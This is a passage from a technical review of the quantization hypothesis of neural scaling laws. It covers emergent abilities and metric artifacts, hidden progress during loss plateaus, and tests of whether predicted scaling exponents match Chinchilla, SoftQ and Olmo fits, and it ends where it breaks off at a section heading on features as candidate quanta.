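They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values and trained it further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5 percent of the mixture was MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, one group of runs stayed near zero and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing among four options. The losses of these runs also formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their distribution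 had a single peak (p < 0.001). When more than 20 percent of the mixture was MMLU questions, every run scored around the level of random guessing or higher.

These experiments show that some abilities are close to all or nothing in a single run. But the addition task tests models on numbers longer than any in training, and the language model was mainly relearning how to format an answer. The quantization model describes the loss on ordinary text like the training data, and most of what a model learns about such text may not be so all or nothing.

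*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies a setting closer to ordinary training. It uses Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size, and reports that abilities appear sharply and at random times during training, when a model learns the attention patterns required for a task. This is compatible with Michaud's check, which also uses Pythia models, because a test of one ability may depend on one attention pattern, while a token from ordinary text may depend on many things.

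### How scoring can create a jump

An abrupt improvement on a test may also come from how the test is scored. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported cases of emergence have this cause.

Suppose a model answers a two-option question by choosing the option to which it assigns the higher probability. A small model assigns the right option a probability of 0.499, so it scores 0. A slightly larger model assigns it 0.501 and scores 1. The cross-entropy loss barely changes, from 0.695 to 0.691 nats. The Brier score, which here is the square of the probability assigned to the wrong option, goes from 0.251 to 0.249.

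A test made up of such questions would go from 0 to 100 percent. But real questions differ in difficulty, and if they cross the halfway point at different model sizes, average accuracy rises gradually. A cut-off therefore makes a test's average accuracy rise sharply only if many questions cross it at about the same model size.

Exact-match scoring can produce a steep rise without this condition. It counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so if a model gets each token right with probability p and the errors are independent, it gets an L-token answer right with probability p^L. The table shows the case L = 5.

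| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 24% | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

As a model improves on each token, the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion, but the chance of a fully correct answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Small tests make this rise look more abrupt. A model with an accuracy of 0.1 percent has about a 90 percent chance of getting every question wrong on a test of 100 questions, so it seems to lack the ability completely.

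Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When the researchers scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that would have to change to make them correct, the improvement was gradual. A test with many more questions showed that even the smallest model was better than chance.

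Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, the collection of tasks that Srivastava and colleagues had analysed. More than 92 percent of the cases of emergence that an earlier annotator had listed used one of two scores, exact match or picking the most probable option. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to improve suddenly in multiple-choice accuracy, the jump disappeared under the Brier score. Schaeffer and colleagues could also create emergence where nobody had reported any. As small image-compression networks grew, their average error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly.

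These results are strong evidence that a jump in a test score is not enough to show a jump in what a model has learned. They are weaker evidence about whether skills are discrete. The four GPT-3 models are far apart in size, with a factor of 26 between the largest two, so a sudden change between those sizes would be hard to tell from a gradual one. The smoother scores are averages over many questions and tokens, and the quantization model predicts that averages over many skills are smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they called the quanta hypothesis "very interesting".

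### When a continuous score hides a jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) includes a figure that, as Michaud's essay describes it, supports a reply to the metric argument. On multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong options rise together as models grow and separate only later.

A continuous score can hide an abrupt change in one skill by mixing it with another, just as a score with a cut-off can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose three models answer questions with options A to D. The smallest gives each letter a probability of 0.001, because it doesn't recognise that a letter should come next. The middle one gives each letter 0.24. The largest gives 0.85 to the right letter and 0.05 to each of the others. The loss on the right answer falls at both steps, from 6.9 to 1.4 to 0.16 nats, but the first drop comes entirely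 from learning the format. Only the largest model can tell right answers from wrong ones, so comparing the options with each other would show a jump between the middle model and the largest.

Some jumps also remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that several tasks, including one about the periodic table and one about phonetic script, still show discontinuities after Schaeffer and colleagues' change of metric.

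Improvement that starts at a tipping point in the training loss may still be gradual as resources increase. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, lowering the loss by 9 percent takes about 3.5 times as many parameters, so an improvement that looks like a sharp corner on a plot against loss could extend over a wide range of model sizes. The results do show that models can make considerable progress on text in general before they make any on these tests.

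### Progress beneath a flat loss

On some tasks, even the loss, which the metric argument relies on to reveal gradual progress, stays flat while the network is changing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied this on single parity problems, in which a network sees n random bits and has to find the k bits whose parity gives the answer. The experiments used 10, 20 or 30 input bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered, and covered 15 kinds of network with many training settings. In every combination, with a suitable learning rate, at least 20 percent of runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Almost all of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved rapidly.

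Training does not appear to be a random search that looks like no progress until it happens to hit on the right bits. If it were, some runs should succeed very early, since each guess would be as likely to be right as any other, but none did over a million trials. How long a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues explain the delay by a small signal in the gradient. At the start of training, the gradient is on average slightly different for the relevant bits than for the others. Each step strengthens the connections to the relevant bits a little, but the loss doesn't fall until the network can combine all of those bits. The researchers tracked this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew steadily during the plateau, and its growth differed from that seen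 when training on random answers.

For a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, they proved that the error stays at or above 49 percent for nearly all of the training time when k is at least 3 and the number of input bits is large. The multiplication causes this delay, as it does in the model by Nam and colleagues.

In two of the 15 kinds of network, the error fell steadily from the start, with no plateau. Both were wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power. Whether a parity is learned suddenly therefore depends partly on the network. This is a problem for the quantization model's first hypothesis, that the quanta are a property of the prediction problem.

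### Quiet features

Distance from the starting weights shows that a network is changing but not what it has learned. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for specific intermediate results. They trained small transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and multiplication, finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum (maximum subarray), and several problems on graphs (sets of points joined by links). For each amount of computing power, they searched over model sizes and training settings and kept the run with the lowest loss.

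On six of the ten tasks, the loss barely fell over a wide range of computing power and then dropped quickly. The other four, all graph problems, showed two distinct phases only when the model size was fixed and the data varied. The slow phase also depended on the task's difficulty. The maximum subarray task had no slow phase with lists of 8 numbers, but one appeared as the lists became longer.

Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to see what the networks had learned during the slow phase. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. For the addition task, for example, a probe was trained to predict the carry at each position. The researchers trained each probe on 10,000 examples and compared it with a probe on the same network with random weights. Probes could predict several useful quantities well before the loss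 dropped. Naidu and colleagues call these "quiet features".

They then removed the direction a probe had found in the activations and measured the loss again. As a control, they removed random directions.

| Task | Feature removed | Loss before | Loss after | Loss after removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | 7.5 × 10^−10 | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10^−10 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 7.5 × 10^−10 | 7.5 × 10^−10 | 8.5 × 10^−10 |
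| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | 1.5 × 10^−10 | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10^−5 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Points waiting for a visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |

Most of the features matter, though one has no effect in 16-bit addition and a large effect in 32-bit addition. The addition networks in the table already had almost no loss, so for them the test shows that a finished network uses the carry, but not that the early version of the carry present during the plateau led to the drop. Many quiet features became harder to read after the drop, and the networks with the most training may have replaced them. The average over 17 output bits could also stay flat while one or two of them improve.

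Even so, the result complicates the idea that a network has either learned a quantum or not. A network in the slow phase computes the carry but does not yet add correctly. Counting the carry as a separate quantum does not easily resolve this, because the quantization model defines a quantum's usefulness by how much it lowers the loss, and at this stage the carry barely lowers it. The features also did not appear strictly in the order in which they depend on one another. Some quantities appeared at the same time as others that the standard algorithm computes from them.

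### Splitting the loss of a language model

Researchers know where to look for hidden progress in addition and parity because these tasks have known parts, but they don't know where to look in ordinary text. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for detecting sudden changes without a list of skills. It addresses polygenic tokens by splitting the loss on each token into parts that may improve at different times.

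Like the Geometry model, the method treats training as movement through the space of parameters. At a series of checkpoints, it finds the directions in which the average loss curves most strongly. It then works out how much of the change in each token's loss comes from movement along each direction. For a direction b, this is approximately

change in loss along b ≈ (slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance moved along b)

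plus a correction for curvature. If the network moves 0.1 units along b and the token's loss falls by 3 nats per unit in that direction, the method attributes a drop of 0.3 nats to b. Adding these up over training gives every token one curve per direction. Finally, the method groups tokens whose curves for the same direction have a similar shape. A token can belong to different groups for different directions, so it can depend on several skills.

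Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They measured 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit, but not whether the digit needed a carry. The table shows each method's purest group and the share of groups whose sharpest change of pace came after the average loss had levelled off.

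| What the method groups by | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each token | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameter | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by direction (POLCA) | 97% | 36% |

They then applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. For several groups, the loss along their direction dropped suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens fell smoothly.

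This is the most direct evidence that gradual tokens might combine several abrupt changes, but it has weaknesses. The method defines the start of a breakthrough as the moment when a curve's pace changes most. Even a gentle curve has such a moment, so the 36 percent in the table measures how late the changes came rather than how abrupt they were. The comparison of the purest groups also favours POLCA, which regroups the tokens for every direction and so has more chances to find a pure group.

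A deeper difficulty is that the network moves along many directions at once, so a sudden drop in loss along one can coincide with a rise along another, and the prediction then improves slowly or not at all. In one Wikipedia example, two groups of similar noun phrases moved in opposite ways along the same direction. To connect a direction to a skill, the researchers would have to undo the movement along it and check that the model lost that skill and little else. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and compute-heavy curvature calculations, so they tested it only on small models.

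### A weaker hypothesis

Michaud's 2026 essay favours a weaker version of the quanta hypothesis, in which networks learn only some skills discretely. This fits the evidence much better than the version in which they learn every skill discretely. Induction heads form within a short part of training, and small transformers either learn to add longer numbers or mostly fail, but predictions of many ordinary tokens improve gradually.

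The explanation of scaling laws depends little on every skill being discrete, since the power law in the model by Nam and colleagues still holds when rarer skills are learned gradually. Dropping that assumption does more harm to the hope of understanding a network by listing its parts, since the list would cover only the behaviour that comes in separate pieces.

The weaker version is also harder to refute, because any gradual improvement can count as an exception. It would be more informative with an estimate of how much of the fall in loss comes from discrete skills, but no experiment so far has provided one for a large language model.

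Such an estimate would require a formal definition of discreteness, which the hypothesis still lacks. Training changes the weights in small steps, so no skill appears instantly, and "abrupt" has to mean fast compared with something else. One possible measure is the share of a skill's learning time that its main improvement takes. In the model by Nam and colleagues, if a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes 48 percent of its learning time. If the same skill starts at a millionth, the rise takes 27 percent. The two cases differ only in their starting weights.

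Another possible definition, suggested by the experiments with many seeds, is that a skill is discrete if separate runs fall into two groups with few in between. This is easier to test and does not depend on how quickly a curve rises. But it would miss a skill that every run learns abruptly at the same step. It would also have to specify what to measure, since halfway through a parity plateau a network's weights have made a good deal of progress that does not show in its loss.

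## Whether the predicted exponents match measured scaling laws

The quantization model makes one prediction that researchers can check without finding, or even defining, a single skill. The same list of use frequencies determines how fast the loss falls with parameters and how fast it falls with data. Since α_N = α and α_D = α/(1+α), the two exponents must satisfy

α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N)

A measured α_N therefore leaves no freedom in α_D, which must always be the smaller of the two.

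### Predicted and measured data exponents

Michaud and colleagues compared this relation with exponents from many earlier studies and found the data too messy to support or contradict it. In their own measurements on the Pythia models, the parameter exponent was 0.083, which predicts an α_S of 0.077, but the measured values of α_S were between 0.037 and 0.06. Extra training steps therefore helped less than predicted, whereas in multitask sparse parity they had helped more than predicted.

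The best-known fit for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 of them and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α_N + B/D^α_D

where E is the loss floor and A and B are constants. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model with 70 billion parameters that the same team trained. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, fitted the formula again. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published figure, and left out five outliers. More recently, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, fitted it to transformers with 60 million to 1 billion parameters.

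| Fit | α_N | α_D predicted | α_D measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit, 2022 | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Chinchilla, refit, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Olmo transformers, 2026 | 0.252 | 0.201 | 0.213 |

The first row is a poor test because the 2020 formulas have no floor and, for such small exponents, the prediction hardly differs from α_D = α_N. The last row agrees best with the prediction, but Merrill and colleagues warn that their individual exponents are very uncertain. The remaining two rows, both Chinchilla fits, use largely the same training runs but give conflicting results.

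The original fit slightly favored the quantization model, since its exponent of 0.285 is closer to the predicted 0.253 than to 0.339, the value that the manifold and kernel theories would predict. But Besiroglu and colleagues report that the fitting program averaged the errors over the training runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before it had reached the best values. The original team confirmed this. The published uncertainties were also far too small, since uncertainties that small would have required about 600,000 training runs.

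In the refit, α_D is 0.366 with a standard error of 0.02. The predicted value of 0.258 is about five standard errors below this, while α_D = α_N fits well. The better analysis therefore favours the theories without discrete skills, including Liu's, in which both exponents are about one third.

The same disagreement appears in how best to divide computing power between parameters and data. If the quantization model is right, data must grow as N^(1+α), where N is the number of parameters, to keep either from becoming the bottleneck. With α = 0.35, a network ten times as large needs 22 times as much data, so tokens per parameter should more than double. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter over a wide range of computing budgets. They used the reconstructed data,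 so this result isn't independent of the refit. However, Hoffmann and colleagues had also estimated the best split by two methods that don't use the formula, and in both, data and parameters grew at about the same rate.

Counting parameters differently can bring the predicted α_D closer to the measured 0.366, but no adjustment tested so far in this comparison closes the gap. The theory doesn't specify whether to include the parameters that encode the vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted a constant of up to about 40 million, nearly the size of the smallest network, in every network's parameter count. α_N ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, while the measured α_D stayed the same within its error. Those values of α_N predict an α_D of 0.17 to 0.32. Predicting 0.366 would require an α_N of 0.58.

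### Two ways to repair the prediction

The prediction for data assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as much data to learn. More generally, if the k-th most common skill takes an amount of data proportional to k^ν, the number of skills learned grows as D^(1/ν), and α_D = α/ν. In the basic model, ν is 1 + α. The refit requires a ν of about 0.95, which is within error of 1, so each additional skill would take about as much extra data as the one before it, however rare it is.

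The Domino model gives exactly this result for training steps. Most of the Chinchilla runs would fit that case, because a network that sees each example only once can train for more steps only by using more data. The learning times that Michaud and colleagues measured in multitask sparse parity, which grew as p_k^(−0.81), would close only part of the gap, raising the prediction from 0.26 to 0.32.

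The other fix changes how many parameters each skill needs. In the extension by Minniti and colleagues, the k-th quantum needs a number of parameters proportional to k^δ, and α_N becomes α/(1+δ). With α = 0.58 and δ = 0.66, both exponents match the refit without changing the basic model's learning times.

Both repaired models fit perfectly, but they imply quite different lists of skills, one with α = 0.35 and the other with α = 0.58, and the two measured exponents are not enough to choose between them. Each repair also removes the relation that made the original model testable.

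The two repairs could in principle be distinguished by training networks for many passes over a small fixed dataset, so that they have time to learn everything in it. If the Domino repair is correct, α_D should return to about α/(1+α) in this setting, because an optimiser can speed up the learning of rare skills but can't teach a network a skill that its training set never uses. If the second repair, which concerns parameters, is correct, α_D should be the same whether or not networks are trained this way.

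### When parameters and data are both scarce

Each exponent so far applies when either parameters or data are scarce and the other is plentiful, but real training runs are usually short of both. In the basic model, only the scarcer resource limits the loss, whereas real networks can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. For example, according to the refit, a network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has an excess loss of about 0.71 nats, and a network twice as large reaches the same loss with about 12 billion tokens.

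The Chinchilla law allows this trade because it adds a separate penalty for each shortage. A second option keeps the idea that both resources limit a single quantity, the number of quanta learned, but makes the limit soft. The reciprocal of that number becomes a sum of two terms, one for parameters and one for data, which gives

L = E + (A/N + B/D^(1/(1+α)))^α

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the Quanta law and credit it to Michaud's 2026 essay. With unlimited data, the excess loss falls as N^(−α), and with unlimited parameters, it falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), as in the basic model.

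Let P be the excess loss a network would have with unlimited data, and Q the excess loss it would have with unlimited parameters. The Chinchilla law gives a total excess loss of P + Q. The basic model gives the larger of P and Q. The Quanta law gives (P^(1/α) + Q^(1/α))^α, which for α = 0.5 is the square root of P² + Q². If P is 0.3 and Q is 0.4, the totals are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, respectively.

The laws differ most clearly in which networks they predict will perform worse when data are scarce. Suppose P is 0.4 for a small network and 0.1 for a large one, and a smaller dataset raises Q from 0.1 to 0.3.

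| Law | Extra loss for the small network | Extra loss for the large network |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quanta, α = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Basic model | 0 | 0.20 |

Under the Chinchilla law, removing training data raises the loss by the same amount for networks of every size. Under the other two laws, it raises the loss more for a large network, because a small network lacks the capacity to learn most of what the missing data would have taught it.

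### A test with repeated data

Xu and colleagues tested this directly by training networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 or 400 million unique tokens of web text. This is very little text for networks of that size, so they read it repeatedly, between 16 and 64 times in the chosen runs. Networks trained like this tend to memorise their data, so the researchers used strong weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. They tuned its strength, the learning rate and the number of passes for each of the 20 combinations, so the results approximate the best loss attainable with each network and dataset.

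Scarce data raised the loss more for larger networks. Under the best-fitting law, training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raises the loss by about 0.26 nats for the smallest network and about 0.44 for the largest. The fitted Chinchilla law predicts an increase of 0.35 nats for every size.

That best-fitting law is one the researchers proposed themselves, called SoftQ. With U for the number of different tokens, it is

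L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The extra constant ρ determines how sharply the formula changes from one limit to the other. With ρ = 1 the formula is the Quanta law, and as ρ grows it approaches the basic model's rule. If ρ equals α, the outer power disappears, leaving a Chinchilla-style additive law with the data exponent that the quantization model predicts.

They also fitted a law in the style of Muennighoff and colleagues, which keeps the additive form but replaces N and D with effective amounts, so that each further pass over the data and each surplus parameter counts for less. The number of surplus parameters depends on the amount of data. The table gives the root-mean-square error in nats for all four laws. For the held-out test, they fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and then predicted the five runs with 400 million. The last column covers a separate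 set of runs by Kim and colleagues.

| Law | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 runs | Error on held-out runs | Error on the runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff-style | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law's result is perhaps the most impressive, because the law has the fewest constants and still halves the Chinchilla law's error on the held-out runs. SoftQ's errors are smaller still, below 0.01 nats on all five held-out runs. The Chinchilla law's largest held-out error was for the smallest network, whose loss it underestimated by 0.06 nats. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Muennighoff-style law, since the researchers took five of its seven constants from the Chinchilla fit and adjusted only the other two.

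The choice of law affects practical estimates. Xu and colleagues estimated how much extra data their training method, which hides random tokens from the network, was equivalent to. With 300 million tokens, the estimate was 17 percent more data under the Chinchilla law, 28 percent under SoftQ, 42 percent under the Quanta law and 55 percent under the Muennighoff-style law.

None of this makes the Chinchilla law wrong for ordinary training, in which networks see mostly fresh text. Merrill and colleagues fitted it to networks with up to about 1 billion parameters, then used it to predict the losses of two transformers with 7 and 32 billion parameters, with errors of 0.3 and 1.7 percent. The five outliers in the Chinchilla data were large networks with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. They may be an early sign of the same failure, but nobody has established why their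 losses were so high.

### Whether the better fit is evidence for skills

The success of SoftQ is good evidence that parameters and data limit the same quantity, but much weaker evidence that this quantity is a number of discrete skills. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the quantization model does not determine their formula. The model predicts two limits, and the formula is a convenient smooth curve between them. Parameters and data could also limit a single quantity in a kernel learner, the number of eigenmodes it has learned, and a similar soft limit on that number would make scarce data hurt large networks more than small ones.

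The exponent 1/(1+α) on the data term is specific to the skill account, but the comparison does not isolate its effect. The laws with this exponent are also the only ones that put a soft limit on one shared quantity, so either feature could be responsible for the good fit. The Muennighoff-style law has a free data exponent and couples the two resources, but it adds two separate penalties instead of using a shared limit. It would support the skill account if a law with a shared limit and a free data exponent fitted no better than SoftQ, and that exponent came out near 1/(1+α).

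The fitted constants are another reason for caution. In the quantization model, α describes how often text requires each skill, so it should be the same for networks that learn from the same kind of text. Xu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used the same source of web text, but the SoftQ fits give an α of 0.14 and a loss floor of 0.31 nats for the first set of runs, and an α of 0.59 and a floor of 2.44 nats for the second. Over a narrow range of sizes, a slow fall towards a low floor looks much like a fast fall towards a high one, so the fit can predict losses very accurately without measuring α. The constant ρ, which has no clear meaning in terms of skills, also differs between the two fits, at 0.80 and 1.45.

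Two fits of the Chinchilla law weakly support the quantization model. When the researchers fitted the law to their repeated-data runs, with both exponents free, α_N was 0.52 and α_D was 0.29. In the runs by Kim and colleagues, they were 1.16 and 0.46. The quantization model would predict data exponents of 0.34 and 0.54. Both are too high, but they are much closer than α_D = α_N. The Domino repair would also lead one to expect the exponents to move in this direction when data repeat. But the Chinchilla law fits these runs badly, so its exponents are weak evidence.

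### An architecture that can express more

Merrill and colleagues use the quantization model to explain why one architecture might learn more efficiently than another. Their language model, Olmo Hybrid, has 7 billion parameters and closely resembles an earlier transformer, Olmo 3. The main difference is that recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet replace three out of every four attention layers. A recurrent layer updates a fixed-size summary with each new token, which suits tasks such as tracking a variable's value through a program. Merrill and colleagues prove that a network with both kinds of layer can express some tasks that neither kind can express alone.

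Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35 percent fewer tokens, and the same score on the MMLU test with 49 percent fewer. It isn't obvious why an advantage on a few formal problems should help so broadly. The explanation adds three assumptions to the quantization model:

- An architecture can express each task with probability 1 − ε, regardless of how common the task is.
- Learning a task the architecture can express lowers the loss by Δ where the task applies. Learning an approximation to one it cannot express lowers the loss by Δ′, which is no larger than Δ.
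- A task the architecture can express takes C parameters and T relevant tokens. A task it cannot express takes C′ parameters and T′ tokens, which are at least as large, because the network has to store something like a table of common cases in place of a compact procedure.

Under these assumptions, a more expressive architecture has the same scaling exponents but a lower curve. For example, suppose that 10 percent of tasks are inexpressible and that each of these takes 11 times as many parameters as an ordinary one. The average task then takes 2C parameters. If learning the table of cases eventually helps as much as the real procedure would (Δ′ = Δ), the network needs twice as many parameters to reach any given loss as one that could express every task. With the same number of parameters, the more expressive network would have room for skills further down the list, including many that the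 old architecture could express but had no space for. This is how the theory connects a few formal problems to general performance.

To test the theory, the team trained transformers and hybrids of seven sizes and fitted the Chinchilla law to each architecture. With all five constants free, the uncertainties were too wide for a useful comparison, although the exponents were consistent with being equal. The team then fixed both exponents at 0.22 and fitted the other constants. The data constant B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95 percent intervals did not overlap. Because the exponent is so small, this 12 percent difference means the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data to match the hybrid's data term. The parameter constant A and the floor E showed no clear difference.

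This is solid evidence that the hybrid uses data more efficiently, but it is only loosely connected to skills. The fit sets α_N and α_D to the same value, whereas the quantization model would predict an α_D of 0.18 if α_N were 0.22. The results are also slightly awkward because the best-fitting version of the theory assumes that inexpressible tasks take more data but no more parameters, and one would expect a long table of cases to need more parameters than a short procedure.

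Experiments with other designs gave mixed results. Hybrids built with Mamba2, a less expressive recurrent layer, scaled worse, as the theory predicts. But Gated DeltaNet's summary can flip sign as well as fade, which is thought to give the layer part of its expressive power, and removing this ability barely changed how the networks scaled. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a potential disagreement with the theory and suggest that the layers may help for some other reason. They also caution against relying on the model's precise numbers.

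### Board games

In language, nobody can count how often each skill is useful. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied board games, where it is at least possible to count positions. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, using a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. The frequencies of the positions in its games follow a power law, for a reason similar to the one Minniti and colleagues suggest for skills. Games branch, so a few opening positions come up often, while the many later positions are each rare.

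The networks reduced their error on positions roughly in order of frequency, as the quantization model predicts. The common early positions are also harder to evaluate, because most of the game is still to come, so if difficulty had determined the order, the networks should have learned the late positions first.

In some games, however, making the network larger eventually made the program play worse. These games have an unusual frequency curve, in which positions from the end of the game are among the most common. Neumann and Gros found signs that larger networks concentrated on these final positions, which matter little for who wins, and became less accurate on the more important early positions.

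The loss of accuracy on early positions is hard to reconcile with the second hypothesis of the quantization model, in which a larger network keeps every skill of a smaller one and adds more. The result also shows that frequency differs from importance, because a network can closely match the frequencies in its training data and still get worse at the task its developers care about. But positions are only a stand-in for skills, since one skill may apply to thousands of positions and one position may require several skills. To measure how often skills are used, researchers would have to identify the skills inside the network.

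## Whether separate skills can be found inside trained networks

Several methods divide a trained network into parts that might be its skills. They produce parts whether or not the network has separate skills, since a clustering program set to find 400 groups will return 400 groups. A list of parts is therefore not evidence for quanta by itself, and researchers need a way to tell real parts from those the method created.

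### What would count as a separate skill

In the quantization model, a quantum is indivisible and lowers the loss on a certain share of the data, which suggests several tests. If researchers remove the mechanism behind a skill, the loss should rise on the predictions that use it and barely change on the rest. If they remove half of the mechanism, the loss should still rise on all of those predictions, because a mechanism whose halves serve different predictions is two skills. The same unit should reappear when they change an arbitrary setting of their method, such as the number of groups, or retrain the network from another seed. The method should also find no units in something that has no separate parts.

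Induction heads do fairly well on these tests. Removing them from small models eliminated much of the benefit those models got from context, and they appeared in models of very different sizes. But Olsson and colleagues found them by studying one behaviour closely, and a language model might have millions of quanta. Listing them all would require a method that finds many skills at once.

### Grouping predictions by their gradients

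Michaud and colleagues proposed a four-step method in 2023 for finding separate skills inside trained networks. It is based on the idea that if a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, that mechanism's parameters should matter for both predictions, so the gradients of the loss on the two tokens should be similar.

1. Choose the predictions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens on which the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, had a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that it gave the correct token a probability above 90 percent. They left out tokens that the model could get right by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because these are very common and the method grouped them badly.
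2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each token, leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and scale it to length 1.
3. Compare every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs in all. The cosine similarity c is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The formula 1 − arccos(c)/π turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. Sort the tokens into groups by spectral clustering, which looks for sets of tokens with high similarity inside each set and low similarity between sets. The main analysis used 400 groups, so the average group had 25 tokens.

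Many of the groups made sense to a human reader. In one, the model continued a numbered sequence. The correct tokens were different numbers, so a shared output alone cannot explain the group. Another group contained line breaks in text with fixed-width lines, where the model needs some measure of the current line's length. Most groups involved predicting a single token, usually for the same reason. Others had no evident theme.

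On a model trained on the TinyStories collection, the same method found groups for the word "time" after "Once upon a", for the comma after a phrase like "a few moments later", and for nouns that had already appeared in the story.

These groups also allow a rough test of the third hypothesis, that use frequencies follow a power law. The Pythia models had a parameter exponent of 0.083, so the size of the k-th largest group should fall as k^(−1.08). Because the number of groups is arbitrary, Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers and measured the slope of the outer edge of the resulting curves of size against rank. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was about −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the prediction within that uncertainty.

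This is a very weak test, though. The slope is −(α+1), so the measured slope implies an α of 0.24, while the expected α is 0.083. Halving the excess loss would take 18 times as many parameters if α were 0.24 and about 4,200 times as many if it were 0.083. An uncertainty of 0.2 covers most of the parameter exponents measured for language models.

The method also failed to recover a known slope, giving about −1.1 on multitask sparse parity, where the researchers had set it to −1.4. If it erred by the same amount and in the same direction on the language model, the true slope there would be near −1.5, well away from the prediction. The sample of 10,000 tokens was also small. If the expected law held, at most about a dozen of them would use the hundredth quantum, and about one would use the thousandth.

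The choice of tokens may matter even more, because the sample excludes tokens on which the Pythia models are uncertain, and those tokens account for most of the models' average loss. The group sizes therefore describe how often the model uses certain skills on its easiest predictions, and that frequency could follow a different law on text in general.

Finally, the clustering puts every token in exactly one group, and so assumes that all tokens are monogenic. Michaud and colleagues called this assumption "likely unrealistic" and their method neither very principled nor scalable. POLCA, a later method by Kangaslahti and colleagues, removes the one-group restriction. The groups in the 2023 study are also only sets of predictions, which suggest where a mechanism might be but do not isolate one that researchers could remove.

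### Features as candidate quanta

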